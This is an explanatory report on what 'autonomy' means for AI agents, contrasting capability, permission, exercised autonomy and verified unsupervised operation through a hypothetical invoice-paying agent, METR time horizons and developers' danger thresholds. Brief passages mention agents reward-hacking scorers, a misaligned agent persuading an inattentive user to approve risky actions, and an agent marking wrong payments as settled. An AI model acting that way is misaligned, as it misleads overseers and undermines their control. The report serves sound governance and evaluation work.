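# Defining autonomy for AI agents: capability, permission and verified unsupervised operation

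## What do people mean when they call an AI agent autonomous?

An AI agent is a system that uses AI models and tools to take actions towards a goal over several steps. Agents write and run computer code, search the web, manage files and operate business software. Companies often advertise them as autonomous, but the word has no settled meaning. Some people use it for an agent that can finish a task alone, others for an agent that has permission to act without approval. It can also describe an agent that nobody watches, or one that people have good evidence they can leave alone. An agent often has some of these properties without the others, so two people can agree that it is autonomous and still disagree about what it can do, what it is allowed to do and whether it needs supervision.

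### How an agent works

Most current agents run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to write replies to instructions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes the agent as a loop around such a model. The model plans how to make progress on the task, the system acts with the available tools, the model receives the outcome, and the cycle repeats. Software called the "harness" turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back to it, while software called the "scaffold" gives the model access to tools, memory and services. The harness can also include checkpoints where the agent must wait for a person's approval, so the same model can run with more or less freedom depending on the software around it.

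A hypothetical company uses an agent to check and pay supplier invoices. An invoice for £4,200 for 60 office chairs arrives by email. The model reads it and issues a search for the matching purchase order. The harness runs the search and returns an order for 60 chairs at £70 each, which matches the invoice total. The model then issues a search for the delivery record, which shows that only 50 chairs arrived. The agent could pay £3,500 for the chairs delivered, write to the supplier, or hold the invoice and tell a clerk. The model chooses which to do based on the result of the previous step, because no programmer specified it in advance.

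That is the usual line between autonomy and automation. A simple program could compare the invoice, the order and the delivery record, pay when all three match and reject everything else. It would work without a person, but its programmer would have fixed every step beforehand. Reid and colleagues do not count a system without the loop as an agent. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) similarly distinguish agents that execute predefined workflows from agents that act independently, and suggest that the latter may need more rigorous safety checks and monitoring.

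The line is blurry, since chess engines and rule-based automation also have loops, as Reid and colleagues acknowledge. An older definition, from the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), covers both sides of the line by describing autonomy as a capability that makes an action automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". The Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, traced the engineering use of the word to the spinning-ball governor that regulated steam engines.

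Not everyone defines an agent by its loop. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition, even among the leading developers. OpenAI emphasizes the result, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes the method, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools.

It also matters whom the agent works for. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines the user as whoever issues the initial request, whether a person or another AI agent. In the paper's example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, which makes the chatbot the specialist's user. A "principal", a term from law and economics, is the party on whose behalf an agent acts, as a client is the principal of an attorney. In the invoice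 example, the clerk who tells the agent to work through Monday's post is the user, and the company whose money it spends is the principal. Mixing up these roles can hide a lack of human involvement. If a second AI agent sent the invoices to the invoice agent and approved each payment, the invoice agent would have a closely involved user but no human involved.

### Agency and autonomy

Feng and colleagues distinguish agency from autonomy, though many writers treat them as one idea. They define agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which in practice depends heavily on the tools an agent has. They use "intention" loosely, to mean an impetus for action, so as to avoid claims about machine minds. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unchecked in the background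 all day has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has a wide range of tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) turns this distinction into two scales of five levels each. The agency scale runs from reasoning over supplied text, through reading outside sources, to making changes that are hard to undo, with payments at the top. The paper treats whether a person must approve an action as a matter of autonomy, and whether anyone can reverse it as a property of the action itself. So when the company connects its invoice agent to the bank, the agent's agency goes up even if the clerk still approves every transfer. If the clerk then stops approving transfers, the agent's autonomy goes up, but the payments remain just as hard to reverse.

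Safin and Balta also argue that the two scales are conceptually separate but constrain each other in practice. They say an agent should be able to do less when people have less chance to catch an error. This is plausible, but they offer it as a design principle. They call their diagram of the trade-off a sketch and assume no formal relationship between the scales.

Other researchers use "autonomy" and "agency" differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of agency, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) uses the two terms almost interchangeably because autonomy is the only component of agency its experiments vary. A finding about "more agentic" systems may therefore be about better tools, less supervision or both.

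### Four senses of "autonomous"

Even with agency set aside, "autonomous" covers several claims about the same agent.

| Term | Meaning | The invoice agent, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What an agent can do when it has the chance, whether or not anyone allows it | It can match an invoice to an order and send the right sum |
| Granted autonomy | How far designers or owners let an agent act without a human's involvement | The company lets it pay up to £5,000 without approval |
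| Exercised autonomy | How far an agent in use actually acts without a human's involvement | The clerk looked at 6 of last month's 800 payments |
| Verified unsupervised operation | Work without supervision that evidence shows to be acceptably safe and correct, for stated tasks and conditions | Auditors tried it on realistic invoices, forgeries included, and its errors stayed within the company's limit |

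Suppose first that the agent is able to pay invoices but not allowed to do so on its own. It handles the whole job well in trials, but the company has a clerk approve each transfer. Feng and colleagues point out that a capable agent still has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Their scale names five roles for the user, from operator to observer. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also separates capability from permission in its scheme for controlling agents. At one level, an agent may analyse and propose actions but cannot carry out anything consequential. At the next, it may act once a human or an equivalent outside check has approved. Above that, it acts alone within set bounds. The invoice agent could move through all three levels without any change in its ability to read invoices.

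An agent can also have broader permissions than its performance justifies. After an impressive demonstration, a manager might let an agent pay invoices without approval. The agent pays most of them correctly, but sometimes treats a supplier's reminder as a new invoice and pays twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against confusing permission with performance, since a system may have broad permissions and still perform poorly on extended tasks. Reid and colleagues also distinguish the ability to succeed under given conditions from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. Even an honest demonstration in which the agent handles one reminder correctly doesn't show how often it will do so, which the company needs to know.

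The last case is the easiest to miss. The written policy says that a clerk approves every payment, but after some quiet months the clerk starts approving them fifty at a time without opening them. Granted autonomy is still low on paper, and the log shows a human approval for every transfer, but the agent is in effect working alone. Nobody has tested whether it catches forged invoices that carry a real supplier's name and a fraudster's bank account. It might catch every one, but the quiet months don't prove it, because there may have been no forgeries, or one may have gone unnoticed. Finding out how people actually use agents requires observation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) takes this approach and analyzes millions of interactions between people and agents.

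One recent definition fits none of the four senses. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an agent as autonomous only when no principal retains authority over it. The invoice agent never qualifies, however long it runs alone, because the company can still revoke its instructions. If one agent builds another and keeps no authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step. The paper calls running without help "operational self-sufficiency", a feature of behaviour that any agent may have. Its definition of autonomy is close to what people mean by an autonomous region or state, and agents that meet it are worth worrying about. But it would exclude most of the products now sold as autonomous agents.

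### Where the distinctions come from

This discussion predates language models. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank, in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and proposed a ten-step scale for dividing the work between operator and computer. At the bottom of the scale, the person decides and acts. In the middle, the computer proposes an action and carries it out if the person agrees, or unless the person objects in time. At the top, the computer decides and acts without consulting anyone. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the scale was meant to counter a popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. He added that it was not originally intended as guidance for design.

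Designers used it that way anyway, and by 2012 the US military had funded many studies of "levels of autonomy". The Defense Science Board reviewed them and judged them "not particularly helpful" to design, and even counter-productive. The levels drew attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together. They also implied that a vehicle runs at one level for a whole mission, when a real mission involves many simultaneous functions, some controlled by a person and others by the machine. The Board urged the Department of Defense to drop the levels and decide what the human and the computer each do for every function and phase of a mission.

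The invoice agent has the same problem. It may read invoices with no oversight, need approval for payments above £5,000, and never be allowed to change a supplier's bank details. Any single number for the whole agent would mislead somebody. It is less clear that the criticism applies to scales that describe one action at a time, since the Board mainly objected to using levels as a roadmap for building vehicles. Levels have come back into use. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces the idea from Sheridan and Verplank through the standard levels for self-driving cars, and adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues.

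A year after the Board's report, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) took up its criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* and added a distinction that is still useful. They observed that in everyday speech, autonomy can mean self-sufficiency (the capability to take care of oneself) or self-directedness (freedom from outside control). Neither guarantees the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA let them do. A sizeable team of engineers managed them closely because a failure would have cost so much. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. Over-trust is the opposite mistake, giving a machine more freedom than its competence warrants. The company that makes its clerk approve every payment by a thoroughly capable agent may be under-relying on it, and the manager who removed approval after one demonstration was over-trusting.

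Self-sufficiency corresponds closely to capability. Self-directedness covers both granted and exercised autonomy, because freedom from control can be a matter of policy or of what happens in practice. Bradshaw and colleagues also argued that both qualities depend on the situation. A household thermostat does its job well alone, but nobody designed it to work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. Similarly, the invoice agent might not be designed to handle a supplier who bills in another currency.

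The fourth sense also has a precedent in the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), where trust became the central issue. The Board asked for systems that are trustworthy by design for their missions, and for people or other machines to be able to tell whether a system in use is working reliably and within its competence. An invoice agent that never makes a mistake would still fail the second requirement if the company had no way to tell that it was reliable.

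### Why the choice of definition matters

The definition of autonomy determines what assessors test. If autonomy is capability, the obvious test is to give the agent invoices and count the correct payments. To test granted autonomy, an assessor would read the agent's permissions and try to get it to exceed them. To test exercised autonomy, they would study the logs and watch the clerk. Feng and colleagues observe that current evaluations rely mainly on capability benchmarks, and argue that if autonomy is a separate design decision, researchers should measure it separately.

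The sense of "autonomous" being used also changes what a result means. Suppose the agent handles 194 of 200 test invoices correctly, or 97%. That is a strong score for capability, but it doesn't show what the company permits or what the clerk does. It is also hard to interpret as evidence for leaving the agent alone. At 800 invoices a month, the same rate would produce 24 mistakes, and it matters greatly whether those are late payments or transfers to a fraudster. The test invoices also may not resemble the ones the company actually receives. Lassiter and Bent raise a similar difficulty for research in general, where people apply the word "agent" to systems with quite different abilities and then struggle to compare or reproduce the results. They also cite a user study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

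The definition of autonomy also affects who may switch off supervision. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) says that agents act with less human oversight, which leaves more room for them to misread what a user wants. If autonomy is simply capability, a good enough test score can look like permission, and the decision tends to pass to whoever ran the test. Feng and colleagues treat it as a design choice for the developer. In the invoice company, the clerk who stopped opening the payments has in effect already made the decision, without the authority to do so and perhaps without noticing. If autonomy required verification, the decision would pass to whoever has the standing to judge the evidence. For some high-risk uses, the law requires human oversight whatever the company would prefer.

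## Is autonomy the ability to finish tasks without help?

Under the capability definition, an agent's autonomy depends on the hardest task it can finish without help, regardless of its permissions or who is watching. People who build and test agents often use "autonomy" this way, partly because this ability is easy to test. But to measure it, they must decide which tasks count and how often the agent must succeed, and researchers have chosen quite differently.

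### Six levels adapted from cars

In their section on autonomy, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe "the capacity to perform actions without external direction or control", though they call it "agency". An agent with this capacity can plan a series of steps towards a goal and carry them out without somebody guiding each one.

They observe that the field has no standard way to grade this capacity and propose six levels adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars. The last column of the table below applies each level to the invoice agent.

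| Level | What the agent can do | The invoice agent, for instance |
|---|---|---|
| A.0 None | Act only as its principal dictates | The clerk specifies every step |
| A.1 Restricted | One automated task, with the principal directly overseeing the rest | It reads the totals, and the clerk oversees everything else |
| A.2 Partial | A range of tasks, with the principal engaged and ready to take over at any time | It matches and pays invoices while the clerk follows along |
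| A.3 Intermediate | Most tasks alone, with the principal's input on critical decisions | It asks the clerk whether to accept a new supplier |
| A.4 High | All tasks in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | It handles every domestic invoice and leaves foreign ones to the clerk |
| A.5 Full | All tasks, without oversight or control | It runs the whole process and nobody can step in |

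The levels don't quite match the definition, because they mix what an agent can do with how closely its principal supervises it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also write that higher autonomy always means less frequent or weaker oversight, but an agent can become more capable without being supervised less. The scale makes most sense if each level stands for the least supervision under which the agent can do the work properly. That would be a testable claim about the agent. The paper sets no tasks or success rate for such a test, so two assessors could reasonably put the same agent on different levels.

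Full autonomy, the top of the scale, means that the principal loses control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider it undesirable unless the system's effects on the world are wholly contained and its capabilities are both robustly aligned and significantly limited.

### The most complex task an agent can finish

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues do set a pass mark. They define an agent's autonomy as the greatest task complexity it can complete end to end, above a chosen success rate and with statistical confidence. If SR(k) is the share of tasks of complexity k that the agent completes, and H is the success rate that somebody demands, then

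Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

The paper measures complexity from a record of the agent's actions, down to single clicks. Software groups these actions into steps that each have a purpose, then groups those steps into larger ones. In the paper's example, a few clicks become "adjust title fonts and sizes" and "switch between color themes", which together make up "edit layout and theme". A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains, so the layout task has a complexity of two. Each larger step also counts as a task, so an agent that fails at a whole project can still provide evidence about which parts it can do.

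Wang and colleagues rejected a count of raw actions as a measure because it depends on how the agent's software works, and human completion time because it depends partly on the human. Their own measure is rather narrow. The theory of task complexity they draw on also covers how much the parts of a task depend on one another and how much the situation changes along the way, but they leave both out because benchmark descriptions don't give enough information to estimate them. This is a serious gap for the invoice company, since a forged invoice may take no more steps to process than a genuine one.

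Their examples also suggest that the step count is only a rough guide to complexity. Opening a section of an online dictionary is at level 1 and implementing a reinforcement learning algorithm is at level 14, which seems fair. But looking for instructions in a model's README file is at level 8, while writing the functions that load and prepare three datasets is at level 4. Most programmers would probably reverse those two. Since the count comes from what agents did, a long and fruitless search may look like a complex task. To check the ordering, Wang and colleagues asked a language model to compare tasks at adjacent levels, and it judged the higher-level task more complex in 82.6% of comparisons.

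The formula can overlook failures at lower complexity levels, and its result can change sharply with H. Suppose the invoice agent completes 96% of tasks at complexity 1, 91% at complexity 2, 84% at 3, 62% at 4 and 81% at 5. With H at 80%, its autonomy is 5, even though it fails more than a third of the tasks at complexity 4. With H at 90%, its autonomy is 2. The formula also omits the "statistical confidence" in the verbal definition. An agent that completes four out of five tasks at some level meets an 80% threshold, but five tasks are too few to rule out a true success rate of 30%.

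Wang and colleagues collected available records of agents at work on 43 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They plot success against task complexity instead of giving each model a single level, and The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* (2026) describes the curves as falling in every domain. Even in software engineering, which supplies most of the tasks, success drops sharply as complexity rises. Agents do better on design tasks. In fields other than computing, business and office work, most tasks have a complexity of 6 or less, so the data show little about harder work there. Agents are best at self-contained mental work and at producing output, and they struggle to find information or coordinate with people, particularly on simpler tasks.

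The comparison between models rests on less evidence, since only a few coding benchmarks allow a fair one. On those, Anthropic's Claude models did better than OpenAI's GPT models, and the OpenHands scaffold did better than SWE-agent, mostly at medium complexity. Wang and colleagues warn that these advantages may not hold at other levels of complexity. The records also come from agents that are now old, so the curves are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to current products.

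The practical advice will probably stay useful for longer. If an agent misses an 80% success target on "implement a reinforcement learning algorithm", the user can split the job into smaller tasks and hand over the ones the agent completes often enough. The agent's autonomy then depends on the size of the task. It might complete a small task without help but only assist with the larger job.

### How long the task would take a person

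METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, uses the measure that Wang and colleagues rejected. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the "time horizon". An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours is expected to complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. It uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

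METR then prepares the agent on a small separate set of tasks, where its staff look for the scaffold that suits the model and fix failures unrelated to ability. The agent attempts each task in the main set six times. METR uses software and reviewers to find "reward hacks", in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, and rescores those runs where necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve that relates success to human time. One way to write it is

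p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Suppose h is four hours and β is 1. A one-hour task then has odds of four to one in the agent's favour, or 80%, so the 80% time horizon is one hour. With β at 2 the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon moves up to two hours.

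According to METR, a time horizon measures how hard the tasks are that an agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would. A 50% time horizon also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every task of that length. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its time horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest.

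Kasirzadeh and Gabriel discuss this kind of measurement under "goal complexity" rather than autonomy. That is reasonable, because the curve doesn't show how closely anyone supervises the agent. The measurement still relates to autonomy because the agent gets no help during the test.

### The current figures and how far to trust them

The first four estimates below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The last comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and is for a model that followed soon after.

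| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for the test to measure well, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human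 Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The original paper had found a doubling about every seven months. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours, about a working week, near the top of the likely range.

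The trend is more robust than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Uncertainty in the human times matters most for long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks in the January set that it rated at eight hours or more.

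Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. In METR's data, 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

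In a note for METR (2026) on the method's limitations, one of the original paper's main authors objects to several common readings. Horizons differ between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter on computer tasks that depend on reading the screen than on software tasks. The 80% horizon is not a fully independent measurement, because a single curve with two adjustable numbers produces both it and the 50% horizon. A model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model improves on very hard tasks. In a separate analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) judged that the 80% figures should perhaps be about 20% higher, and found it hard to rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase. The available tasks do not support estimating a 99% horizon.

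The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project. In earlier work, METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

A model can have a time horizon of a working week on tasks with checkable answers and still be unable to do a much shorter piece of work that depends on judgment. The clearest sign of this is in the November update. METR asked models to design new evaluations, which is part of its own staff's job, and the staff found none of the evaluations useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

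### Why danger thresholds rest on capability

A company that wants an agent to handle its invoices needs to know how well the agent will usually do, while someone worried about an agent helping to attack a power grid needs to know the most it could do. AI developers' safety policies address the second concern by setting danger thresholds, which are levels of capability at which the developer has to put stronger safeguards in place.

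For that purpose, even a low success rate can be alarming. An agent that succeeded in only 5% of its attempts to break into a computer network would be too unreliable to sell as a security tool, but an attacker could run it a hundred times. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, as the tasks that GPT-5 always failed show, and repeated attempts on a target the agent can't breach will all fail. However, an attacker can often choose another target. The invoice company can't use repetition in this way, because it can't make a payment a hundred times and keep only the correct one.

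Permissions offer little reassurance here because they apply only to a particular installation of the agent. The company may require a clerk to approve every payment, but a criminal who obtains the same model can leave that requirement out. A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider everyone who might run it, including people who will deliberately remove its restrictions. The model's capability goes with it into each setting, although the available tools will affect what it can accomplish.

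A test can't directly establish the upper bound on an agent's ability, because although a success proves that the agent can do the task, a failure may only mean that the testers set the agent up badly. For example, when METR moved to new testing software, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher on the same tasks with the old software, and METR concluded that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold. Testers looking for danger therefore try to get a model's best performance before they conclude that it can't do something. Developers can also set the threshold below the level of ability they fear, so that an underestimate doesn't immediately lead to disaster.

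A 50% horizon of a working week is therefore a good reason to investigate how a model could be misused, but a poor reason to leave it unsupervised with a week's work. The METR author who wrote about the method's limitations says that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, especially where errors are harmful and hard to spot.

### From working alone to speeding up research

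Several developers' thresholds concern AI research itself. If AI systems could do that research, progress might become too fast for safeguards to keep up. Feng and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously, such as AI research, as a sign of danger. The test in Anthropic's policy at the time was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely.

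The other two companies set thresholds for both automating AI research and speeding it up. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a "High" threshold for a model that helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would, and a "Critical" threshold for fully automated AI research or a comparable leap in the pace of progress. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one level for AI use that substantially accelerates progress and another for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

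Full automation is autonomy in the capability sense, but a model can accelerate research without being autonomous in that sense. A model that needed a researcher's help every ten minutes would fail any test of working alone but could still double the researcher's output. This difference became important in May 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, METR thought the survey of how staff used the models was weak evidence and that the argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

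Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that by August, Anthropic was saying in its public risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered an overall speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

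METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, estimated that the company was progressing on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate.

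The second finding rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analyses, and reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. It spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central judgment.

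Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from its current models. The policy allows this because the threshold covers both observed and expected acceleration. Such a rule makes sense because safeguards take time to build, and a company that waits for proof may have to improvise them after the danger has arrived. But the filing does not resolve whether the August report was right about the models of the time, which METR had questioned.

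Anthropic's danger threshold has moved far from autonomy, though it keeps the logic of an upper bound. It depends on how fast research goes when people and models work together, so nobody has to show that a model could do the research alone. Judging by METR's November results for open-ended work, today's models probably couldn't do all of it alone.

### An agent that needs one approval

Feng and colleagues object to measuring an agent's danger by whether it succeeds autonomously. Suppose a safety policy treats the ability to earn money independently as a warning sign. One agent passes the test alone, while another does the same work but fails because it stops once for a person's approval. A pass-or-fail result makes the second agent look safer, yet a user who clicks "approve" gets the same outcome from both.

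This seems right as a criticism of a test that allows no human involvement. It matters most when the user is the source of the danger, because a fraudster will approve every step of a fraud. An approval step could be a real obstacle to an agent acting against its user's wishes, but only if the user reads the request and would refuse it. Feng and colleagues themselves worry that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

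The best defense of the capability definition is to have the assessor supply the approvals and see what the agent achieves. Feng and colleagues suggest a similar "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first works alone and a standby user then provides more and more help until it reaches a set success rate. This measures the least user involvement the agent needs to do the job. For assessing danger, the kind of help matters more than the amount. Clicking to approve an action contributes no skill, so the assessor should attribute the whole achievement to the agent. A password provides access, which an attacker may or may not have. If an expert has to correct the agent's plan, the agent lacks expertise that most attackers would struggle to provide.

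With that change, the definition still measures what an agent can contribute, but "without help" no longer means that no human steps in. Testers also need more runs and have to decide how competent the standby user should be. Acceleration thresholds avoid the problem by measuring what people and models achieve together. But they only work for a developer that can observe its own research, and they would not show what a stranger could do with the model.

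A related problem is that in ordinary work, asking for help is often the right thing to do. If an invoice names a supplier the company has never used, a good clerk would ask someone about it. On a strict reading of Wang and colleagues' definition, an agent that asks has not completed the task without human intervention, while an agent that guesses correctly has. A benchmark built on that reading would reward guessing. Its designers could avoid this by counting a well-judged question as a success, but they would have to decide in advance which questions are well judged.

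### What a success rate leaves out

A more basic objection is that a success rate counts all failures equally. Suppose two invoice agents each handle 97 invoices out of 100 correctly, but one sets the other three aside with a note for the clerk, while the other pays them into the wrong accounts and marks them as settled. The two agents could score the same on either Wang and colleagues' measure or METR's, because both measures count abandoned and botched tasks as failures.

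Ignoring failed attempts is usually tolerable for a danger threshold, because they add little when the question is whether an agent could ever carry out an attack. How an attempt fails still matters somewhat, since a failed break-in gives the defenders a chance to respond only if it sets off an alarm.

For someone deciding what to delegate, the best reply is to specify in the task which failures are acceptable. The company could count an invoice as a success if the agent either pays it correctly or holds it with an accurate explanation, and count a payment to the wrong account as a serious error. This fits the capability definition, which leaves open what "complete" means. The company could then measure the agent's success rate on routine work separately from its rate of serious errors, and set a much stricter limit on the errors.

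That reply works for failures the company has thought of. It works less well for unexpected failures, which may get worse as agents improve. The METR author who listed the limits of time horizons expects that doubling an agent's horizon will not double the automation it brings. Even if people have to step in half as often, the agent will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. A clerk can correct a misread total in a minute. But if an agent has spent the equivalent of a working week reorganising the supplier accounts on a mistaken assumption, somebody has to find the assumption, then work out which later changes depended on it.

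## Is autonomy a matter of what an agent is permitted to do?

The invoice company can require a clerk's approval for every payment on Monday and drop the requirement on Tuesday, while the model, tools and score on test invoices stay the same. On the permission view, the agent has become more autonomous. Feng and colleagues hold a version of this view, treating autonomy as a choice developers make for a given set of capabilities and a given environment. A very capable agent can then have little autonomy, and a mediocre one can have a lot if its task is simple and well defined.

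Organizations already treat people this way. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, a framework from ExxonMobil, point out that an employee may be fully able to do a job and still have to ask first. Permission can also vary with the setting. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots, gives the example of a machine that can run a warehouse alone but shouldn't automatically be given the same freedom in a care home. The scheme assumes the robot is equally capable in both places. That is probably too simple, since a robot that moves reliably among shelves may do worse among frail people. But even if it performed equally well, the care home would have good reason to be stricter.

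### One agent, five kinds of user

Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role. To show that the levels don't depend on capability, they keep the agent and the request the same at every level. The agent can operate a computer, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

| Level | User's role | How the work goes | What the user controls |
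|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and leads the research. The agent suggests searches, summarizes reports on request and offers code completions | The agent takes no action until the user invokes it or approves |
| L2 | Collaborator | The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The agent reads reports while the user analyzes data | The user can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
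| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which topics to explore further | The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| L4 | Approver | The agent chooses its own sources and data. It stops for a password, an access key or a yes to its proposed report format | The user approves or rejects, and can say in advance which actions need approval |
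| L5 | Observer | The agent works around every obstacle and delivers a finished report | The user can read the activity log and shut the agent down |

L3 and L4 are the hardest levels to tell apart, because both agents might stop before writing the report. The L3 agent asks what the user wants from the report, while the L4 agent has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks only for confirmation. The user therefore contributes knowledge and preferences as a consultant at L3, but little more than consent or access as an approver at L4.

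Higher levels aren't inherently better. Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes expert work and for people who want to practise a skill, and L4 for work with many small decisions where a mistake does little harm. They are wary of L5 because errors can compound when nobody steps in, but they make exceptions for closed environments and for cases where the user's involvement would make the result worse, such as when the material is too complex for the user to follow.

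The levels describe how a product is being used better than they describe the product as a whole. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 30 prominent agents and found that a single chat product could operate at L1 in ordinary conversation and at L3 to L5 in its "deep research" mode. HubSpot's agents ran at L1 to L3 while a customer was setting them up, then at L5 once changes in the customer's data could trigger them. People use the same ChatGPT Agent interface to get a simple answer and to assign a task on the web, so they may not anticipate when a request will have consequences outside the chat.

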